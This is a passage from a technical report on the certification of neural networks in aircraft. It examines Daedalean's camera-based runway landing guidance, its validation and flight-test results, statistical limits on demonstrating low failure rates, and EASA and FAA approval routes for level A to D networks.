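In this process, data partly take the role that code has in DO-178C. Developers measure which operating conditions the images cover, rather than which lines of code the tests exercise. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of three position variables into ten intervals each, giving 1,000 boxes, about 700 of which contained at least one image. Most of the empty boxes were positions too dangerous to fly in. Also dividing the aircraft's three orientation angles this way would give a million boxes, five times the number of real images.

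The missing test set is a serious gap. Developers look at the validation results repeatedly while they adjust a network, so the final network may just happen to suit those images. A test set avoids this because developers don't use it until the end. Daedalean left it out because of the cost and because the system was still in its design phase.

### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar runways

The study gives the extractor's errors at one stage of its training. The table's last column shows how often the error in the position of the runway's near end was within the network's stated standard deviation. If the errors were Gaussian and the stated standard deviations correct, the figure would be 68 per cent.

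| Validation images | Median error in the runway's near end (pixels) | Median error in the left-right angle | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from approaches used in training | 1.6 | 0.4° | 76% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 0.5° | 80% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 0.4° | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 0.9° | 28% |
| Runways left out of training | 17.3 | 1.7° | 27% |

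On runways left out of training, the median error for the runway's near end was about ten times as large as on familiar runways. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways. Its uncertainty estimates were also far too small on the unfamiliar runways, which could cause errors in both the Kalman filter and the detector of unfamiliar images.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

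On 31 March 2021, a pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew the system on a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing. FAA staff observed the tests. The two flights included 18 approaches, and each ended with a landing at Orlando Melbourne International Airport.

| Runway | Approaches flown | Earlier approaches recorded for training | Main observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 4 | 25 | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway in sharp turns |
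| Vero Beach 12L | 4 | 0 | Guidance on two approaches and none on the other two, when a parallel runway was in view |
| Vero Beach 12R | 3 | 0 | Guidance despite severe glare, with distance and altitude slightly too low |
| Sebastian 23 | 7 | 2 | Guidance began closer to the runway as the light faded |

The system worked during the first landing at Melbourne. The second landing took place in the evening, in light too low for the system's operating limits, and the system did not detect the runway. The FAA pilots noted that they could still see it.

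Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. But their appendix shows that on two approaches during the second flight, the system tracked something outside the runway and gave erroneous guidance. The detector of unfamiliar images was off during the flights because it was unfinished. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the later version easily recognises this situation, but they report no flight with it. Their hazard assessment classifies erroneous guidance without a warning as major if a pilot is flying and catastrophic if the aircraft lands itself.

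The flights measure accuracy only roughly. On the first approach, the angles stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS angles most of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues assume a GPS uncertainty of 10 metres, which is almost 0.4 degrees in the glide slope at the near end of the operating range. They show a plot for each approach but give no overall error.

The flights were more useful for revealing faults that the study's simulations could not, because the simulations added random errors, drawn from a fitted distribution, to the correct runway outline. In flight, the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, which caused the losses in sharp turns. The system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

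The system underestimated distances and altitudes at Vero Beach because the runway width in its database was wrong. If the database width is 5 per cent too small, an aircraft 2,000 metres away appears to be at 1,900 metres, and its estimated altitude is also 5 per cent too low. The angles remain correct, so a pilot who watches only the deviation from the glide slope won't notice the error.

### What a generalisation bound promises

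Developers can measure a network's average error on recorded images, E_in. What they need is its average error on all the images it could meet in operation, E_out. A generalisation bound limits the difference:

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ.

If developers draw their images at random from the operating conditions, the difference is smaller than ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. This guarantee applies to the average error, so the error on a particular image can still be large. It also fails if the aircraft flies in conditions that the images do not represent.

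Bounds based on the training images become very loose for large networks. When training selects one network out of N possible ones using n images, a standard bound on the error rate is

ε = √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

The term ln N is there because some of the many candidates will fit the recorded images by luck. Each of the four extractor networks has about 2.25 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, N is 2 to the power of 72 million, and ln N is about 50 million. With 200,000 images, ε is about 11, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 250 billion images.

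Newer bounds are tighter because they use properties of the trained network, such as how far it can be compressed. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guarantees just over 5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, for a network whose measured accuracy was 65 per cent.

Testing on separate images avoids the problem, because the network is already fixed and N is 1. With 30,000 test images and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.8 percentage points. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore use test images for the guarantee and recommend the other kind of bound for identifying networks that are too complex for their data.

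In their own calculation, Balduzzi and colleagues divide each error by its stated standard deviation and assume that the results are Gaussian. For a million test images, they put the true average within 0.029 standard deviations of the measured one, with a one in ten million chance that the bounds are wrong. Daedalean did not have a test set of that size. The calculation uses errors from at most about 12,000 validation images, on the assumption that a million would give the same values. With 12,000 images, the margin would be about 0.26 standard deviations. Balduzzi and colleagues also left out one runway because its errors were biased.

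Even a precise average is weak evidence about rare failures. If errors are Gaussian, they exceed six standard deviations about twice in a billion images. Suppose that in one image out of 100,000 the network follows the edge of a taxiway and is wrong by 20 standard deviations. This changes the average by only 0.0002 standard deviations, well within the margin, but makes errors above six standard deviations about 5,000 times as common. In the study's plots, the errors depart from a Gaussian distribution mostly at the extremes.

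### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Counting failures directly requires no assumption about the shape of the errors. The upper limit of about 3/n for failure-free flight hours also applies to separate trials, such as images or landings. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

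(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free trials needed | Flight time if every image were an independent trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 83 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 139 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 139,000 hours |

A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n. Labelling would also be a problem. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that 20 people would need about six weeks to label a million images, so the same team would need almost 350 years to label three billion. If a whole approach counts as one trial, 18 successes out of 18 would show only that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent.

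### Why video frames are not independent trials

The flight times in the table are far too short because, as with TaxiNet, errors tend to persist from one image to the next. Two images taken a sixth of a second apart show the same runway in almost the same light. Balduzzi and colleagues measured this persistence with the integrated autocorrelation time,

τ = 1 + 2·[ρ(1) + ρ(2) + …],

where ρ(t) is the correlation between errors t images apart. In approaches from the training data, τ was equivalent to about 3 seconds, or 18 images. By this measure, 30,000 independent trials would take about 540,000 images, or 25 hours of approaches.

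The real requirement is probably much higher. The calculation first subtracts the average error, so an error that stays constant throughout an approach does not count as correlation. An unfamiliar runway or a wrong width in the database can cause this kind of error. For such errors, a whole approach counts as at most one trial, and a second approach to the same runway adds little. Even after tests at 14 new airports without a failure, the system could still fail at up to 19 per cent of airports.

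### Filtering and separate sensors

A single wrong image matters less if the system combines many images. Suppose the Kalman filter predicts an altitude of 100 metres with a standard deviation of 4, and the camera measures 108 with a standard deviation of 8. The filter gives the prediction more weight because it is more certain, and estimates 101.6 metres.

Averaging 18 independent errors of equal size reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about 4. If all 18 images share the same error, averaging does not reduce it, but a filter that assumes independence will still report a smaller uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated approach paths, with 20 runs of each, and it removed much of the noise. But they drew an independent error for every image, which does not match the correlation they had measured. They suggest using a filter designed for correlated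 errors.

The runway tracker's reliability also depends on misses being independent. The tracker drops a runway after a set number of consecutive misses. If the detector misses a runway in 10 per cent of images, independently each time, the chance of dropping it within five minutes is 1.6 per cent with a limit of five misses and about 1.6 in ten million with a limit of ten. But glare that hides the runway for two seconds causes 12 consecutive misses, enough for the tracker to drop it under either limit.

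Separate sensors offer a better way to reach very low failure rates. For autonomous landing, Balduzzi and colleagues require an independent system to cross-check the guidance. If the camera system gives wrong guidance in one landing out of 10,000, and the check misses one in 100,000 of those errors, both fail together in one landing out of a billion. Demonstrating the two rates separately takes about 30,000 and 300,000 failure-free trials instead of three billion. All 300,000 trials of the check must involve wrong guidance, so engineers would have to create most of them artificially. The calculation also assumes that the two failures are independent, which they would not be if, for example, both systems used the same faulty runway database.

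### Whether statistics are enough

Daedalean has argued publicly for relying on such statistics. In a video presented in Future Transport-News' *Explainable AI* (2022), the company proposes showing that networks generalise and measuring how conditions in use differ from those in training. One advantage is that a good test set measures performance directly, even if nobody understands the weights. The company rejects the idea that explaining networks could make DO-178C applicable to them.

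As a simple way to explain the landing network's output, Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small squares of the image and measured how much the estimated position changed. The network was most sensitive to the runway's corners and edges and to the horizon. This is some evidence that it relied on the right features, though the researchers note that such methods cannot guarantee that a network will generalise.

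In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, published by the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) maintain that a safety argument should connect a model's accuracy, robustness and data to hazards for the aircraft, because analysing the model alone is not enough. Their example is a hypothetical level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. The argument must establish intent (the specified behaviour is the right one), correctness (the system behaves as specified) and innocuity (anything beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm).

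Daedalean's study includes a hazard assessment and assigns the guidance function level C with a pilot and level A without one. But it works through only two of the failure conditions and gives no probabilities for the events that lead to them. It therefore doesn't convert the measured network errors into the failure rate per flight hour that the safety assessment requires.

### What became of the system

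Daedalean later included landing guidance in an evaluation kit for demonstrating its software, according to Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. The first product it took to the authorities was PilotEye, which it developed with Avidyne to detect other aircraft. Avidyne applied for level C approval in December 2021.

The drone developer Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs (Destinus, 2026). It says Daedalean's civil aviation work, including pilot assistance and navigation, will continue. According to ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026), Destinus's chief executive also expects the purchase to speed up work on autonomous systems for interceptors, cruise missiles and drones.

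## Approval rules in Europe and the United States

Neither Europe nor the United States has yet completed a rule specific to neural networks in aircraft. Applicants must meet the ordinary airworthiness rules and agree with the authority on evidence to replace the parts of DO-178C that are not meaningful for learned weights. EASA lists the evidence it wants in advance, as general objectives, while the FAA decides what evidence is needed project by project.

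### EASA's objectives

EASA publishes its objectives in concept papers, which are guidance, not law. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA already applies these objectives to individual products through special conditions and certification review items, which record what a particular applicant must show beyond the ordinary rules.

| Objective | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data meet stated requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels |
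| LM-02, LM-05 | The network meets defined performance measures on independent data that reflect real operation |
| LM-03 | The training software and hardware are known, and qualified if the applicant relies on them as evidence |
| LM-04 | There are quantified limits on how much worse the network could do on new inputs |
| LM-06 | Converting the network for the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour |

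Applicants also have to show robustness, both to small changes in the input and to unusual or adverse situations. EASA is considering formal methods and run-time monitors as possible evidence, so a proof of local robustness could count. The applicant would still have to explain why the changes covered by the proof are as large as those a real sensor produces, and few of the proofs about camera networks would support that claim.

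LM-04 is also difficult, because a large set of test images can provide a limit only for the conditions that the images represent. EASA therefore commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA says the project aims to find concrete means of compliance with these objectives.

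Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's initial position that no item containing a network may have level A or B, and that developers must use supervised learning and finish training before the network enters service. Daedalean's landing guidance could meet the first condition when a pilot is flying, but not when the aircraft lands itself.

A separate scale describes how much a system does without people (EASA, 2026). AI level 0 systems do background processing with no link to decisions. AI level 1 systems assist a person, AI level 2 systems take decisions or actions under human oversight, and AI level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The scale does not measure how bad a failure would be, but AI level 3 systems will often need a high assurance level because nobody is there to correct them.

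### The proposal of November 2025

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal is part of rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, give the European Union's AI Act as the reason for the work. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation, so EASA needs aviation rules that fit those requirements.

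The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation, but it stayed open until March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments as of September 2026. The proposal does not bind applicants until EASA adopts a final text.

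EASA's first proposal sets general standards for all of aviation, so even its final version would not fully show an aircraft manufacturer how the AI requirements fit with existing certification rules. Manufacturers will also need the second proposal EASA plans, which will apply the standards to individual domains.

The concept papers are moving ahead of the regulation. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules and logic) and AI level 3 (EASA, 2026). It is the first of these papers to offer guidance for networks trained by reinforcement learning, such as the collision-avoidance network that Boeing flew in 2021. The earlier issues mention the technique but do not fully address it.

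### The FAA's case-by-case route

US regulations already require every aircraft system to perform its intended function and to keep the risk from its failures acceptable. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for "learned" AI, meaning networks that do not change once in service. "Learning" AI, which continues to adapt in flight, may need new regulations. The FAA treats learning AI as a lower-priority research topic because nobody could check every new version before the aircraft used it.

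The FAA and the applicant work out the missing evidence in an issue paper, which records how one project will deal with a new certification question. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, in which a small network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function has level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

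Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's minimum equipment standards. This was a favourable case for a first agreement because the network replaces an existing algorithm, so its developers can compute the right answer for as many inputs as they like, as the developers of the ACAS networks could with their lookup tables.

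Under the roadmap, guidance would cover low-criticality systems first and more critical ones later. The roadmap scheduled draft policy documents for late 2024 and papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026, but gave no date for advisory circulars, the FAA's general guidance to industry. It gave three to five years, between 2027 and 2029, as a possible timeframe for methods for highly critical networks, harmonised with those of other authorities.

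The type of aircraft also affects the requirements. The FAA considers that level D may be appropriate for a system on a small drone, even if that system could cause loss of control. A collision-avoidance network could therefore need far less evidence on such a drone than on an airliner.

The roadmap includes formal methods and run-time assurance among its research topics. It also raises the question of why a trusted fallback should remain a fallback if it can guarantee safety by itself. During taxiing, braking can't replace the network because it keeps the aircraft on the runway but doesn't get it to the gate. For landing, there would be much less reason to install a network if a conventional system could guide the aircraft safely to touchdown.

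Two technical reports followed in 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June, evaluates verification methods, run-time assurance and plans for handling failures in flight. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, which goes further than the roadmap's preference for existing methods wherever they work. The project behind the report ended in September 2024, so its assessment does not reflect the faster verifiers developed since then.

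### Arguing for a level A network

The July report, by Paul and colleagues, mostly from GE Aerospace, tests a different kind of argument at the most demanding assurance level. The FAA published the report as research, not policy. The argument uses the Overarching Properties, three general properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards do not suit.

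| Property | Definition | What it requires for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour is correct and complete compared with what the stakeholders want | Complete, verifiable requirements, and training data that match the operating conditions and contain no incorrect samples |
| Correctness | The product does what is specified under foreseeable operating conditions | A sound training process, and tests of both the trained network and the version on the aircraft's computer |
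| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable impact | A safety assessment that finds every way the network could contribute to a hazard, and a requirement that deals with each one |

For each property, the argument consists of a claim and a set of premises, and the applicant must supply evidence for every premise. Correctness tests must use data kept separate from the data used to build the network. Conventional parts of the aircraft can still follow existing standards.

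Innocuity is the hardest property to show, and the FAA's roadmap calls it the largest challenge for AI. Reviewers can't search a network, as they can ordinary code, for parts that don't trace to any requirement. Paul and colleagues instead list the network's possible failures and require either the network's own requirements or the systems that receive its output to deal with each one.

A hypothetical system for aligning an aircraft after touchdown has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds a separate neural network that estimates the crosstrack error and heading error. A filter in front of each network blocks images unlike the training data. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Both a loss of steering and wrong steering could be catastrophic, so the system is assigned level A, the strictest development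 assurance level.

The safety assessment traces the causes of these two failures. Misleading estimates can cause wrong steering, and a network can produce them if it reacts badly to noise or a tilted image. The training data must therefore include all known variations of this kind. But a network can also give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it hasn't seen before, and no requirement on the network can rule that out. The flight management system must therefore also announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

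This last requirement is weak protection for a level A function. If a shadow or worn paint misleads all three networks in the same way, their estimates agree and there is no announcement. The report does not give the length of a cycle. If each cycle took one second, the interval at which the training images were recorded, ten cycles would last ten seconds, and an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres in that time. An announcement also does not steer the aircraft, and one of the two versions under consideration has no human to take over. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple notional example, so its details matter less than the lack of a fallback.

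Rejecting a doubtful image only helps if another source can guide the aircraft. If fog makes all three filters reject their images, the system loses its steering data, which the assessment also classifies as catastrophic.

### The evidence behind the argument

Paul and colleagues take their network from earlier research. It has the same design as the small version of TaxiNet, and its images come from the X-Plane simulator. The table compares networks trained on one condition with one trained on all four. The figures are mean squared errors that combine position and heading errors, so lower is better.

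| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training a single network on all conditions greatly reduces the error at night, though the night error is still four to six times as large as in the other conditions. In the morning and under overcast skies, this combined network does worse than a network trained only for the condition in question. The argument uses the combined network.

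These figures fall far short of the evidence needed for level A. A combined average does not show how far the aircraft could stray to one side or how often it would leave the runway. All the images show one runway from a simulated camera on the right wing, so there is no evidence for the networks for the other two cameras. The example requirements include computing the aircraft's angle to the runway, but they set no limit on the error, and they omit the aircraft's sideways position.

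The report concentrates on the form of the argument and does not prescribe how to demonstrate any premise. The innocuity argument depends on showing that an assessment has found every possible failure, which the report acknowledges is hard to prove mathematically. The report also leaves open how to define an abnormal image for the filter, how to test whether data represent a complex environment, and how to detect a network's failures in flight. It has no method for giving a network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor, which a level A safety assessment would need.

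The Overarching Properties therefore organise the evidence but do not supply it. They could still help a reviewer, because each failure in the assessment has to lead to a requirement. The reviewer can then see that the only safeguard against an ordinary wrong estimate is a comparison of three similar networks.

### Two dissimilar networks for a runway sign classifier

Dmitriev and colleagues kept the existing standards and changed the system around the network. Their example is a runway sign classifier, which reads airport signs in camera images. As they interpret DO-178C, a single network can reach level D. To reach level C, they use two dissimilar networks as separate channels.

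The idea comes from conventional aircraft design. ARP4754B allows designers to build a level C function from two level D items if the items are sufficiently independent and the hazard occurs only when both fail. Each network then has to meet only the level D objectives, for which the earlier argument works.

It is difficult to show that the two networks' errors are independent. If each network misreads 1 per cent of signs and the errors are independent, both misread one sign in 10,000. If a fifth of the signs that one network misreads are also misread by the other, perhaps because they are dirty or badly lit, both misread one sign in 500. Different designs and training data make shared errors less likely, but only tests on difficult images can measure the reduction.

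Disagreement between the two channels is also easier to handle when reading signs than when steering. The sign-reading system can withhold its answer and leave the pilot to read the sign, whereas Paul and colleagues' aircraft must keep steering. The classifier's method is therefore closer to practical use, but only for functions where having no answer is acceptable.

EASA might not accept the lower level for each channel. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the level just because a network is one part of a larger system. Two independent channels are a stronger reason to lower it, but an applicant would need EASA's agreement before relying on them.

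### The joint standard

Both authorities expect to use ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together. It would give developers of learned components a process comparable to DO-178C. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), the committee opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025, with replies due by mid-September. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026.

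They missed that date. EUROCAE's June 2026 annual report still lists ED-324 among the standards under development, and it does not appear to have come out since. EUROCAE also plans, according to its work programme, a document with supporting information for June 2027 and a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Developers who use reinforcement learning will therefore have EASA's draft guidance well before an industry standard covers their work.

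After publication, each authority would still have to recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, as both have done with DO-178C.

### Standards first or applications first

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe the European approach as standards first and the American one as applications first. EASA favors general objectives because, it argues, learning changes the development process, so authorities need a new kind of assurance that covers data and training. With published objectives, developers also know what to collect before they have spent years on a product. The FAA concedes in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market.

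The FAA replies that AI techniques and their uses vary too much for a single guideline. It expects real projects to keep requirements in proportion to actual risks. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* supports this approach on behalf of US manufacturers. It recommends regulating the whole system instead of the model, and adding rules only where there are gaps. It also warns that an authority that moves too quickly could create rules that others cannot match.

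The association argues that a system with a neural network should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. This is reasonable for the permitted failure rate, but the same evidence will not necessarily be enough. An authority learns almost nothing about a network from structural coverage, so it has to ask for other evidence to reach the same confidence.

Evidence about individual networks partly supports both detailed test requirements and general objectives. A detailed list of required tests would suit either collision-avoidance networks or camera networks badly, because only the collision-avoidance networks have a reference table. But developers who set their own limits may choose generous ones, as NASA researchers did when they tested TaxiNet. General objectives combined with limits taken from each aircraft's safety assessment would address both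 problems.

In practice, the two approaches overlap. EASA also negotiates with individual applicants, and the FAA takes part in writing the joint standard. Both agencies want to start with less critical functions and networks that stay fixed in service. The difference matters most to manufacturers that want to sell in both markets. An applicant with an FAA issue paper for a level D network may still have to produce the generalisation limits that EASA asks for in LM-04.

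### Whether any safety-critical network has approval

No neural network for a level A or B function appears to have been certified for use in an aircraft by early December 2026. EASA's initial restrictions exclude such networks, and in its roadmap the FAA did not expect methods for highly critical systems before 2027. The approved collision-avoidance system ACAS Xa does not run a neural network. It looks up its advisories in a table, although according to the roadmap, machine learning produced the risk models behind ACAS X.

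Less critical functions are closer to approval. The agreement on Collins's altitude advice settles how to show compliance at level D, a step that comes before approval of the finished equipment. Avidyne's application for PilotEye is for level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work does not mention any.
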